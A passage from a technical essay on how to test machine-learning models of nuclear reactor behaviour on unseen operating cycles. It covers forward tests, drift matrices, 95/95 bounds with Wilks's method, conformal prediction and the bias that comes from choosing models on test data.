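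Freezing the model means fixing the cleaning rules, the list of excluded periods and the choice of score as well as the model's parameters, because all of these can change the result. In one test, Walker and colleagues used two models to predict the flow to a steam generator 24 hourly records ahead. The better model had an average RMSE of 5.63 thousand gallons per minute, which fell to 1.74 when they removed two abnormal stretches from the test data. Removing them reduced the error by a factor of 3.2, more than the factor of 2.2 between the two models' errors. Walker and colleagues reported both figures and explained the exclusions, but a developer who decides what counts as abnormal after looking at the errors can make a poor model look good.

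Because the developer in 2026 already has all 11 cycles on file, they may be tempted to change the method and rerun the four rounds if the results are bad. After a few repeats, cycles 8 to 11 have become selection data. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) warns that a method can overfit the one order of events that happened to occur. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which tested models of loan defaults on nine successive years, let any change made after seeing one year's results affect only later years. A plant can go further and leave cycle 11 unopened until the whole method is final, or save a forecast for cycle 12 and wait for the outcome.

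### Why a middle cycle is easier

Training on later cycles may cause little leakage if whole cycles are kept apart and the boundaries are clean. In an experiment on pure noise, where there is nothing to learn, Li found that five-fold cross-validation on shuffled records gave a correlation of 0.32 between predictions and outcomes. Using five unshuffled blocks, with just as much later data in training, gave 0.004. The leakage depended on how close the later records were to the test records, and a gap between them can prevent it. But Li also points out that a gap can't prevent the harm from training on later data when the process itself is changing.

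For example, suppose the target rises by 0.5 per cycle over five cycles, from 0 to 2, and the model predicts the average target over its training cycles. Error here means the prediction minus the true value.

| Cycle | True value | Error, leave-one-cycle-out | Error, forward test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | +1.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.625 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.625 | −1.00 |
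| 5 | 2.0 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

With cycle 3 held out, the model trains on 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. Their average is 1, so the error is 0, even though the model does not capture the trend. With cycle 5 held out, the training average is 0.75 and the error is 1.25.

In cycle 6, the true value will be 2.5 and the model will predict 1, an error of 1.5. The leave-one-cycle-out errors average half that size, 0.75. With their signs included, they average 0, because overestimates in early cycles cancel underestimates in later ones, so the average bias doesn't show that the model will underestimate cycle 6. In the forward test, the model underestimates every time. The latest error, 1.25, is also too low for cycle 6, but the errors grow by 0.25 per cycle, and continuing that trend gives 1.5.

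Real models are better than this one, and a model whose inputs explain the trend would not have the problem. But the trend in a reactor might come from ageing equipment or a gradual change in how designers load the core, and the inputs may not describe either. The leave-one-cycle-out test hides the problem because it lets the model train on cycles before and after the test cycle and interpolate between them.

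*Evaluating time series forecasting models* compared cross-validation with tests that keep the data in time order. Cross-validation gave reasonable estimates of future error on artificial series whose statistical behaviour never changed, but the time-ordered tests gave the best estimates on 62 real series, many of which did change. The paper also recommends testing over several periods, because the result from a single period can depend heavily on where that period starts.

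A leave-one-cycle-out test still has some use for a plant with 11 cycles, since it gives 11 scores instead of four. If the signed errors show no pattern in date order, drift is probably small and the extra scores are useful. If the errors change from positive to negative over time, as in the table, only the forward scores are relevant to cycle 12.

### How far back to train

The four-round plan uses an expanding window, in which each round adds a cycle to the training data and keeps all the old ones. A sliding window stays the same length because it drops the oldest cycle each time a new one comes in. The loan study used a three-year sliding window, so its model for 2015 learned from loans issued between 2012 and 2014.

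Old cycles help to average out the cycle effect, but they also pull the prediction towards conditions that no longer hold. Take the model that predicts the training average again, and let the target drift by d per cycle. The average of the latest w cycles lies (w + 1)/2 cycles behind the next one. If each cycle also has its own random offset with variance τ², as in the earlier example, the expected squared error on the next cycle, leaving out the noise in individual records, is

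[d(w + 1)/2]² + τ²(1 + 1/w)

The first term grows with a longer window and the second shrinks. With τ² = 1 and seven past cycles:

| Cycles in the window | No drift | Drift of 0.1 per cycle | Drift of 0.5 per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.52 | **2.06** |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 2.81 |
| 7 (all) | **1.14** | **1.30** | 5.14 |

Keeping nearly all the history works best when drift is slow, but when drift is fast, the full history is by far the worst choice and two cycles are enough. An engineer rarely knows the rate of drift in advance and can't estimate it well from a few cycles. An expanding window is therefore a sensible default for a complex model that needs a lot of data, with a short sliding window as one of the candidates in step 3. Like any other modelling choice, the window length should be chosen without using the test cycle.

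Training on the most recent data does not always produce the best model. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) trained fraud detectors on four successive periods and tested each on all four. In two of the periods, a model trained on a different period had the best F1, a score that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Retrained models stayed 6–10% ahead of the original, but all of them declined on later periods. Engineers who plan to retrain after every cycle should therefore retrain in every round of the test. If they plan to install a model once and leave it unchanged, they should also score the model from round 1 on cycles 9, 10 and 11.

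### Baselines and reporting

A model's error means little without something to compare it with. For thermal limit bias, three simple baselines are worth running in every round:

- **The physics model alone.** This is the simulator's offline value with no correction, and it shows whether machine learning adds anything at all.
- **Last cycle's correction.** The engineers add the average gap from the most recent cycle to every offline value.
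- **The historical mean.** They add the average gap from all earlier cycles.

In the table above, the historical mean has the lower expected squared error when there is no drift (top row, 1.14 against 2.00), while last cycle's correction is far better when drift is fast (bottom row, 2.25 against 5.14). Since nobody knows beforehand which case applies, a model should have to beat both corrections. The thermal limit study compared its network only with the first of the three.

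Baselines, like the model, have to be fitted using only training data. For the icebreaker, Chittamuru and colleagues fitted the three coefficients of their physics formula separately to each training set. A correction calculated from all 11 cycles would have an unfair advantage because it would use test data. The baseline in R² has the same advantage because it is the average of the test period.

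The results should list each test cycle in its own row. Suppose a model's average errors on cycles 8 to 11, in hundredths of the thermal limit, are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 2.6. The mean is 1.3, which isn't close to the error in any of the cycles. A designer would want to know why cycle 11 was different, and whether cycle 12 will be more like cycle 11 or the earlier cycles. Pooling all the records would obscure the large error even more if cycle 11 were short or the plant logged it less often. In the BWR data with four cycles, one cycle held more than 80% of the records, so a pooled average would have been little more than that cycle's score.

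Averages across periods are especially hard to interpret when the metric is R². In one validation scheme, Chittamuru and colleagues divided the training data into three separate blocks and validated at the end of each. Ridge regression's R² averaged −12.2, with a standard deviation of 14.8 across the blocks, yet errors in litres per hour were often lower than in the other schemes. Fuel flow presumably varied very little within some of the short validation periods, so even small errors could make R² strongly negative.

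The results table should also have a column for the largest error, because the designer's margin has to cover it. For a thermal limit, the engineers should report the largest underestimate separately, since only underestimates require margin. The largest error tends to rise with the number of records, so the fairest comparison is with the baselines' largest errors on the same cycle. With only four test cycles, the worst cycle tested is unlikely to be the worst the plant will ever have.

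### The temporal drift matrix

Several public benchmarks test models on later data. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collects five datasets that span years or decades, including school portraits, satellite images and hospital records. Its main test trains a model on everything before a fixed date, scores it on each later period, and reports both the average and the worst score. On the portraits, ordinary training reached 98% accuracy on held-out pictures from the training years, 79.5% on average in later years, and 63% in the worst of them.

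Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods, many of them designed to cope with changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. They reported an average performance drop of 20% on later data. That figure is a poor guide to datasets in general, because they included only datasets on which performance fell substantially.

*TabReD* (2024) extended this kind of test to industrial tables, with eight datasets on subjects such as delivery times, insurance and weather. It also reviewed 100 older datasets and found that at least 53 probably changed over time, but only 15 had the dates needed for a forward test. Models that predict from the most similar training records had done very well on earlier benchmarks but mostly lost their advantage on TabReD, much like the matching model in the earlier example, which copied the offset of an old cycle.

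Wild-Time also has a second test that trains a model at each point in time and scores it on the next few periods. In July 2026, Holzinger and Colletti developed this idea into what they call a temporal drift matrix. Each entry Mᵢⱼ is the score on period j of a model trained on all data up to period i. For the rising target and the model that predicts the training average, the matrix of absolute errors is:

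| Trained through | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1 | 0 | **0.50** | **1.00** | **1.50** | **2.00** |
| Cycle 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.75** | **1.25** | **1.75** |
| Cycle 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | **1.00** | **1.50** |
| Cycle 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | **1.25** |
| Cycle 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The bold entries are true forward tests. Holzinger and Colletti summarise a matrix with three numbers. The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal (here 0.5), and the future score is the average of the forward entries (here 1.25). The decay is the difference between them (here 0.75), and a positive decay always means the model does worse on later data.

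Each row shows how one model's error changes on later cycles, but the error may rise only because a later cycle is harder to predict. Comparing entries within a column avoids this problem, because the test cycle stays the same and only the training data changes. In the column for cycle 5, each additional training cycle lowers the error by 0.25. Entries further from the diagonal are relevant to the early stage of core design, when engineers look five or more cycles ahead. The ten forward entries are not ten independent results, because they come from only four test cycles, and four of the entries are for cycle 5.

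Holzinger and Colletti calculate the diagonal on a random 30% of the records held out from each period. That works for separate portraits, but a plant would have to change it, because temporal leakage in hourly data would make the diagonal results look too good and so exaggerate the decay. Holding out blocks with gaps around them, as in the intermediate split described earlier, would be fairer.

### Accuracy and decay

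Holzinger and Colletti calculated these matrices for three tasks: identifying the sex of students in school portraits from 1905 to 2013, predicting star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, and sorting research papers by subject. Their main finding is that the models most accurate within the training period tended to lose accuracy fastest. On the portraits, a large convolutional network scored about 93% in-distribution and lost 13.7 points on later years, while a small, simple network scored about 69% and lost 7.1 points. They suggest that the more accurate models rely on details such as hairstyles, which separate the classes well in one period and then go out of fashion.

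For a plant, a model's score on future data is a better basis for choosing it than its decay. The convolutional network lost more percentage points than the simple network, but it still scored 79.0% on later years, compared with the simple network's 62.3%. Guessing gives about 50%, so the simple network had much less accuracy to lose. Measured from 50%, it lost 37% of its advantage over guessing, and the convolutional network lost 32%. The reviews had a similar pattern. The models with the lowest error in the training period decayed faster than a simpler network that ignored word order, but the best of them were still more accurate on later reviews. Decay is more useful for deciding how soon a model will need retraining.

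The trade-off did not appear for the research papers, where the main types of model scored within a point of each other and all lost about 3 points. The compared networks differed in size as well as design, and on the portraits the smallest versions usually decayed less than the larger ones, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the design.

The rows of the portrait matrix also differ greatly. All 21 models trained on pictures up to 1944 did 8 to 25 points worse on later years than on 1944. When the same 21 models were trained on pictures up to 1978, 18 did better on later years than on 1978. A developer who tested only from 1944 would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who tested only from 1978.

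## How many unseen cycles does a safety claim need?

The four-round test on eleven cycles produces four scores, one per test cycle. A designer planning cycle 12 will want to know how large the model's error could be in that cycle, but four scores provide little evidence of this, even if each one summarises thousands of records.

### Counting cycles instead of records

Suppose five test cycles have 7,000 records each, or 35,000 in total. Because every cycle has its own offset, records from the same cycle partly repeat each other. The effective sample size is the number of independent records that would give an equally precise average. For K cycles with m records each, it is

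n_eff = Km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two records from the same cycle. In the earlier cycle-effect example, the offsets had a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, so ρ is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The 35,000 records are then worth 35,000/5,600 = 6.25 independent ones. Logging ten times as often leaves this figure at 6.25, while a sixth cycle raises it to 7.5.

If the model's inputs explained most of the offset and ρ fell to 0.1, five cycles would provide about as much information as 50 independent records. But engineers would have to estimate ρ from the same five cycles. A claim about a whole cycle, such as its average or largest error, has one data point per cycle regardless of ρ.

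Statistical guarantees often require exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the values would not change their joint probability. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, explain why records pooled across groups fail this condition. Records from one group resemble each other, but a record from a new group has no others from its group in the data. Whole groups can still be exchangeable, so a guarantee about a new cycle has to treat the cycle as the unit.

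### Five cycles without a failure

Call a cycle a failure if the model's largest error exceeds the margin that the designer left. If each cycle fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in five cycles is (1 − p)⁵. The upper 95% confidence bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

Five successes in a row therefore cannot rule out a model that fails in 45% of cycles.

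| Cycles without a failure | Upper bound on failure probability (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

For more than about ten cycles, 3/n approximates the bound well. The bound is the highest failure rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be much lower. One failure in the five cycles would raise the bound to 66%.

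### What the thermal limit errors can support

Counting failures ignores how large the errors were. In the thermal limit study, Tunga and colleagues reported average errors of 0.95, 0.99, 1.03, 1.61 and 0.81 for the five test cycles, in hundredths of the limit. Their mean is 1.078 and their standard deviation, s, is 0.309. If the five values are independent draws from a normal distribution, they give three different answers to three different questions:

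| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average error over many cycles? | 1.078 ± 2.776 × s/√5 | 0.69 to 1.46 |
| How high could the next cycle's average error be, with 95% probability? | 1.078 + 2.132 × s × √(1 + 1/5) | 1.80 |
| What value covers at least 95% of cycles, with 95% confidence? | 1.078 + 4.203 × s | 2.38 |

The first two multipliers come from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. The third comes from standard tables for 95/95 bounds, where we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of cases lie within the bound. With an unlimited number of cycles and the same mean and spread, the third multiplier would fall from 4.203 to 1.645, and the bound would fall by about a third, from 2.38 to 1.59.

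All three results are approximate because the five scores are not independent. Any two models shared nine training cycles, and each test cycle helped to train the other four models. Four of the models were also trained on cycles later than their test cycle, so the true bounds for a future cycle are probably higher.

The normal assumption is also doubtful. Suppose the cycles are lettered in chronological order and an engineer had calculated the 95/95 bound after Cycle C. The first three errors have a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The multiplier for three values is 7.656, so the bound would have been 1.30. The error in Cycle D was 1.61. Under the normal assumption, a result that far above the first three should happen less than once in 300 times.

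For the largest errors, which determine the designer's margin, the same calculation gives a 95/95 bound of 0.056 for the model and 0.116 for the uncorrected simulator, on the scale where 1 is the limit. These bounds are well above the margins that would have covered the five cycles, 0.045 and 0.092 respectively, but the model's bound is still about half the simulator's.

Five cycles support a comparison between the model and the simulator better than they support an absolute bound. The model beat the simulator in all five. If the two were equally good and the cycles were independent, that would happen by chance only 1 time in 32.

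### Wilks's 59 samples

In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks published a method that does not assume a normal distribution, or any other particular shape. In its simplest form, the bound is the largest of n independent samples. This bound covers less than 95% of the population only if all n samples fall below the population's 95th percentile. The chance of that is 0.95ⁿ, and a 95/95 statement requires it to be under 5%:

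0.95⁵⁸ = 0.0510 and 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

The method needs 59 samples, and the time needed to collect them depends heavily on what counts as a sample. If each sample is an operating cycle of 18 to 24 months, one reactor would need 89 to 118 years to provide them. No power reactor has run that long, since the first nuclear power station to supply a grid started up in 1954. An engineer who treated hourly records as independent samples would have 59 in under three days.

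Weaker claims need fewer cycles:

| Share of cycles covered | Cycles needed for 95% confidence | Years for one reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8–10 |
| 80% | 14 | 21–28 |
| 90% | 29 | 44–58 |
| 95% | 59 | 89–118 |
| 99% | 299 | 449–598 |

With five cycles, an engineer can be 95% confident that at least half of all cycles have errors no larger than the largest seen so far. The confidence that this holds for at least 95% of cycles is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

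*Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* explains that an analyst who doesn't know the shape of the distribution must accept a wider interval or a larger sample. The thermal limit calculation produced a 95/95 bound from five cycles because it assumed a normal distribution. Without that assumption, it would have needed 59 cycles.

### Where safety analysts get their samples

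The 95/95 standard is common in US nuclear regulation. eCFR's *Criticality accident requirements* applies it to stored fuel. For example, k in a fresh-fuel rack flooded with pure water must not exceed 0.95, at a 95% probability and 95% confidence level. For a running reactor, the NRC's *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007), which is guidance for reviewers and not law, describes two acceptable approaches. One is a 95/95 assurance that the hottest rod will not lose the efficient cooling that boiling water provides, either in normal operation or in the disturbances a plant should expect. The other is a limit under which at least 99.9% of rods avoid this loss.

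Analysts can meet such standards because most of their samples come from computers. Germany's nuclear safety institute, GRS, brought Wilks's formula into the field in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). To apply it to an accident, analysts:

1. Give every uncertain input, such as a flow rate or a material property, a probability distribution.
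2. Draw one value for each input at random and run the accident code.
3. Repeat this until they have 59 runs.
4. Take the highest cladding temperature from the 59 runs as the 95/95 bound.

The runs are independent because the analyst draws the inputs independently each time. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* reports that Westinghouse's ASTRUM method, which relies on such statistics, has been used to analyze large pipe breaks at many operating plants.

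The bound is often much higher than necessary. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) of Idaho National Laboratory tested it on a normal distribution, where the true 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. With 59 runs, the bound was 2.31 standard deviations above the mean. An analyst can lower it by doing 93 runs and using the second-highest value as the bound (2.12), or by doing 124 runs and using the third-highest (2.03).

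Even a correct 95/95 bound can miss rare problems. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes a hypothetical device with 2,500 possible states, of which about one in 100 clearly violates a safety limit. The chance that 59 random draws miss all of these states is 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%. This is consistent with the 95/95 criterion, which allows up to 5% of states to lie outside the bound. With 458 draws, the chance of missing them all falls to 1%.

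*Statistical considerations on safety analysis* also objects that repeating the whole procedure can easily give a higher bound. A second set of 59 runs has a 50% chance of producing a higher maximum than the first. An analyst who reruns a disappointing set and reports the lower maximum no longer has 95% confidence.

Simulation cannot supply the missing 54 cycles for the thermal limit model. A core simulator could generate hundreds of plausible future cores, and the network could correct the offline values for each, but measuring the network's error requires online values, which depend on detectors in a real core. The runs would show how much the prediction changes if, say, operators depart from the planned rod pattern, but not how accurate the prediction is.

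Accident codes have the same limitation, so the NRC requires separate evidence that they match reality. Its *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) calls for comparing the codes with experiments. If analysts use a code beyond the conditions of those experiments, they should include the effect in the stated uncertainty.

### Pooling reactors

A fleet accumulates cycles faster than a single plant. Eleven BWRs were using the moisture carryover model by 2022, and eleven reactors together complete 59 cycles in about 8 to 11 years.

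Pooling adds the assumption that cycles from different reactors are independent draws from the same population. Cycles at one reactor probably resemble each other more than they resemble cycles elsewhere. If the correlation between cycles at the same reactor is 0.3 and each of the eleven reactors has completed six cycles, the effective sample size is 66/(1 + 5 × 0.3), or about 26. A change that affects the whole fleet at once would reduce it further. In their detector study, Tunga and colleagues warn that a new fuel design or a different way of controlling reactivity could change a cycle's data substantially. If the owner loads the same new fuel at all eleven plants within two years, the eleven cycles that follow may be closer to one new observation than to eleven.

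A pooled bound is also a weaker guarantee for each plant. The 5% of cycles outside it could all come from one of the eleven reactors, and they would then be more than half of that reactor's cycles. Each plant should therefore compare its own few cycles with the fleet's before relying on the pooled bound.

### Hierarchical models and physics

A hierarchical model (also called a random-effects model) is a compromise between pooling the data from all reactors and analysing each reactor separately. It gives each reactor its own average error and each cycle an offset around that average. It moves each reactor's estimate towards the fleet average, and moves it further if the reactor has few cycles.

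The added assumption is that the offsets follow a particular distribution, usually a normal one. Five cycles are too few to test this, and they give only a rough estimate of the distribution's width. Even if the five thermal limit errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.18 to 0.89. Data from other reactors would narrow this interval if errors vary by about the same amount at every plant.

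With a physics constraint, a developer builds a known relation into the model, such as a heat balance or an established formula that the network only has to correct. If the relation explains part of the cycle effect, errors will vary less between cycles. Halving the standard deviation in the thermal limit example would lower the 95/95 bound from 2.38 to 1.73.

This assumes that both the relation and the learned correction remain valid in the new cycle. The developer would still need unseen cycles to show that the spread had halved. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) tested models, including hybrids of physics and machine learning, that predict the heat flux at which boiling stops cooling a surface effectively. The 2,458 test cases came from the same database as the training data, so the result is weak evidence about how physics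 helps under new conditions.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into an interval around its next prediction. It works with any model and does not assume a particular distribution of errors. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no earlier use of it in nuclear engineering. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026) has since applied it to the swelling of reactor metals, and *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026) has applied it to the data that describe how neutrons react with materials.

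The method ranks errors by size. If n past errors and the next one are exchangeable, the next is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the largest. With five past cycles, the probability that the next error won't exceed the largest so far is 5/6, or 83%. For 95%, the engineer needs 19 past cycles, which would take one reactor 29 to 38 years. Dunn and colleagues show that an interval with both an upper and a lower limit needs 39 cycles.

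The number is 19 instead of Wilks's 59 because the guarantee is weaker. The 95% is an average over all the sets of 19 cycles the engineer might have had. Some sets contain no bad cycle and give a bound that is too low. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage for one fixed set of past errors. With 19 cycles, the chance that the true coverage is below 95% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. Reducing this chance to 5% takes Wilks's 59 cycles.

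If part of the new cycle has already run, its records can help. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines past groups with the first few observations from the new one. The method assumes that groups are exchangeable and that records within a group are independent, but hourly plant records are not independent. It also needs a lot of data. With ten past cycles of the same length as the new one, the paper's formula implies that the 95% bound is infinite until two thirds of the new cycle is over.

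### Conformal prediction under drift

All of these results assume that cycles are exchangeable, which may not be true when a plant changes its fuel and equipment. Several methods relax this assumption.

One approach is to measure how much coverage drift could cost. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves that, for independent data and a target miss rate of α, coverage is at least

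1 − 2α − 2d

where d is the average distance between the past distributions and the new one. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With α = 0.05 and d = 0.1, the guarantee is 70%. An engineer who wanted to use this formula would need to know the distance to a cycle that hasn't happened.

The engineer can also give recent cycles more weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that this limits the loss of coverage if older data differ more from the new data. But the weighting leaves less data to work with, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out. If each cycle has half the weight of the next, five cycles have an effective sample size of only 2.8.

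Another option is to restart the interval after each outage, since the outage's date is known in advance. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, studied similar breaks in other fields. After Australia's electricity market switched to five-minute settlement in October 2021, an interval designed to contain 90% of outcomes contained only 51.5% over the next 400 days. Li proposes discarding the old errors at the break and calculating the interval from new ones. In simulations with a large break, the restarted interval's coverage at the 50th forecast was within 3.5 percentage points of 90% on average, compared with 5.2 for the best method that did not use the date. On real data, where most breaks were smaller, the restarted interval did not consistently beat the other methods.

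Li's best guarantee assumes independent errors after the break. If a reactor's hourly errors had a correlation of 0.99 from one hour to the next, as in the earlier copying example, collecting the equivalent of 50 independent errors would take roughly 415 days, more than half the cycle. A restart also can't help a designer before start-up, when there are no new errors.

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change. It widens the interval after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, so that the share of misses settles near its target. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, gives a limit on the share of misses after τ predictions:

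share of misses ≤ α + (α + γ)/(γτ)

Here γ sets how strongly the method reacts to each miss. With α and γ both at 0.05, the miss rate after τ predictions exceeds the target by at most 2/τ. With one prediction per cycle, the guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 45% after five cycles. With hourly predictions over a 662-day cycle, the excess is at most about 0.01 percentage points.

The hourly guarantee is useful to an operator who learns each outcome soon after the prediction, but it doesn't restrict when the misses happen. Fang proves that, without assumptions about how the data may shift, no method with finite intervals can control the chance of a miss for every prediction. An interval has to be set before the outcome arrives, and a sudden change can move the outcome outside it. Fang's method instead controls the average chance of a miss over a long period. In a 662-day cycle, a 5% miss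 rate allows 33 days of misses, which could all be consecutive.

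## When does a future-period test give the wrong answer?

Testing on only a few cycles gives an imprecise result, but a forward test can also mislead in ways that more cycles of the same kind would not fix. A poor model can pass if the held-out cycle lacks the conditions that would make it fail. An unusual cycle, or a test harder than the model's intended use, can make a sound model fail.

### Faults that the test cycle did not contain

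At the reactor labelled S1 in Blue Wave's slides, cycle 20 was the first to load GNF3 fuel. A forward test on cycle 19 would have evaluated a model just before the fuel changed, so a good result would have been weak evidence of how the model would perform in cycle 20. Equipment faults are even easier to miss. If a fault occurs in one cycle out of ten, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that it occurs in none of four test cycles.

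NRC staff ran into a related problem with simulated data. Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor*, used a BWR training simulator to build a monitor for the two recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core. The monitor received seven readings: reactor power and, for each pump, the flow and the pressures at its upper and lower seals. It had two parts:

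- **The detector** trained on four hours of normal operation at full power. It compresses a short stretch of readings and then reconstructs them. A large reconstruction error triggers an alarm, because the network reconstructs unfamiliar readings badly.
- **The classifier** names the fault. Its data came from 3,000 one-minute runs, 500 for each of six faults (a runaway, an upper seal failure or a lower seal failure, in either pump).

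In 27 further one-hour runs, the detector detected every fault, after 7.4 seconds on average, and the classifier identified all 27 correctly. The test was fairly easy because the simulator adds no realistic noise and the classifier's data already included every severity in the 27 runs. That data had 500 runs for each fault, covering severities from 0.1% to 50% in steps of 0.1 percentage points.

Villarreal and colleagues then added a seventh fault, a leaking heat exchanger tube. The detector could not tell the leak from normal operation. They also trained a new classifier with examples of the leak, and it did worse than the original, including on the first six faults.

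Villarreal and colleagues concluded that the seven readings did not capture the effect of the leak. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain these failures, because the detector caught six of the seven faults without having trained on any of them, and the new classifier had trained on all seven. The researchers had used their own judgement to select the seven readings from the 46 quantities the simulator recorded, so one of the other 39 might have revealed the leak. A plant that tested this monitor on ten leak-free cycles would have had ten good results, none of which would have shown that the monitor could miss a leak.

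The same monitor could also fail in a healthy plant. Villarreal and colleagues trained its detector at an average of 98.8% power and did not test it at reduced power. During coastdown, when output declines before refuelling, it might raise false alarms for weeks. A test on the middle of a cycle would not reveal this, which is a good reason to hold out the cycle's last months too.

Developers can partly make up for an uneventful test cycle by adding simulated faults to its records. They should first list the faults that matter and check that each one affects at least one input. In the pump study, however, every simulated fault began instantly, so Villarreal and colleagues did not know how the classifier would handle one that developed slowly.

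### Choosing a model on the test cycle

A test cycle also gives false reassurance if developers use it to choose between models and then report the winner's score. Suppose several models are equally good, with a true average error of 1.0. On any one cycle, their scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2, because each model happens to suit that cycle more or less well. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of them will on average be:

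| Models compared | Expected lowest error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.50 |

A developer who tried 20 versions would report an error of about 0.63 and then see about 1.0 in the next cycle. The effect is usually smaller than in the table because versions of one model share most of their training data and make similar errors. But developers rarely count every version they tried, so the effect is hard to correct for.

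Even a small adjustment can make the test unreliable if it is based on the test data. Villarreal and colleagues first set the detector's alarm threshold at the highest error in its training data. With that threshold, the detector flagged some normal operation, so they doubled the threshold. They describe the change as part of the final test. If they based it on the same 27 runs, those runs can no longer be used to estimate how often the detector would raise false alarms on new data.

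Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, recommend a separate test set for this reason. They accept that using one set of scores for both purposes may be a reasonable compromise when data are scarce. A plant with three cycles may have no alternative, but it should then treat the score as an underestimate of the error.

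### A hard cycle or a poor model?

A single unusual cycle can make a sound model look bad. In the thermal limit study by Tunga and colleagues, the average error was 1.61% of the limit in Cycle D and 0.81% in Cycle E. A plant that tested only on Cycle D and required an error below 1.5% would have rejected a method that met the requirement in the other four cycles.

The simulator's error on the same cycle helps to interpret such a result. Its average gap was also largest in Cycle D, at 5.14. The model removed 69% of that gap, slightly more than the 66% it removed in Cycle B, where the model's error was only 0.99. Cycle D was therefore probably hard to predict, rather than a cycle on which the model failed. This distinction matters when choosing between methods, but the designer's margin still has to cover hard cycles.

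Faulty detectors can also make a sound model look inaccurate. In Blue Wave's example, recalibrating the detector brought the online value down to the model's prediction.

### Holding back the newest data

A forward test can overstate the error of the deployed model, because it scores a model that has not trained on the latest cycles, and the plant will probably want to train on those cycles before deployment. In the earlier cycle-effect example, with no drift, the expected squared error on a new cycle is 1.58 for a model trained on three cycles and 1.45 for one trained on five. The difference can be much larger when the newest cycle contains most of the records, as cycle 23 did in the detector study by Tunga and colleagues.

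Some hydrologists have concluded from this that it is better to calibrate a model of river flow on all the available data and skip validation. The usual practice is to calibrate on part of the record and validate on the rest. Shen, Tolson and Mai (2022), in *Time to Update the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, tried 50 ways of dividing the data, with two models and 463 US river catchments. In later work, *Can hydrologists improve model performance by calibrating their models to discontinuous data?*, they call the usual practice inferior to using all the data for calibration. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, found the study convincing but said the conclusion needed testing with other types of model.

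That caution seems right for neural networks. Hydrologists' conceptual models are far simpler, so they can memorise less of their training data. Shen and colleagues also compared their 50 schemes on a separate test period that none of the schemes had used. Their result supports fitting the final model to all the data, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the model's error without holding data back.

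A plant can test a model on its most recent data and still train on that data by refitting the model after the test. In the earlier example with the steadily rising target, a model trained on cycles 1 to 4 has an error of 1.25 when tested on cycle 5. In cycle 6, the error would be 1.75 if the plant used the model unchanged and 1.5 if it refitted the model on all five cycles. Both are higher than the test error, so withholding recent data does not guarantee a pessimistic score.

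### When shuffled records give a fair score

Some statisticians argue that forecasters often don't need a forward test. In *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) show that ordinary cross-validation on shuffled records is valid for autoregressive models if the errors are uncorrelated. These models predict the next value of a series from its own recent values. In their experiments, cross-validation compared favourably with forward tests because it makes fuller use of the data.

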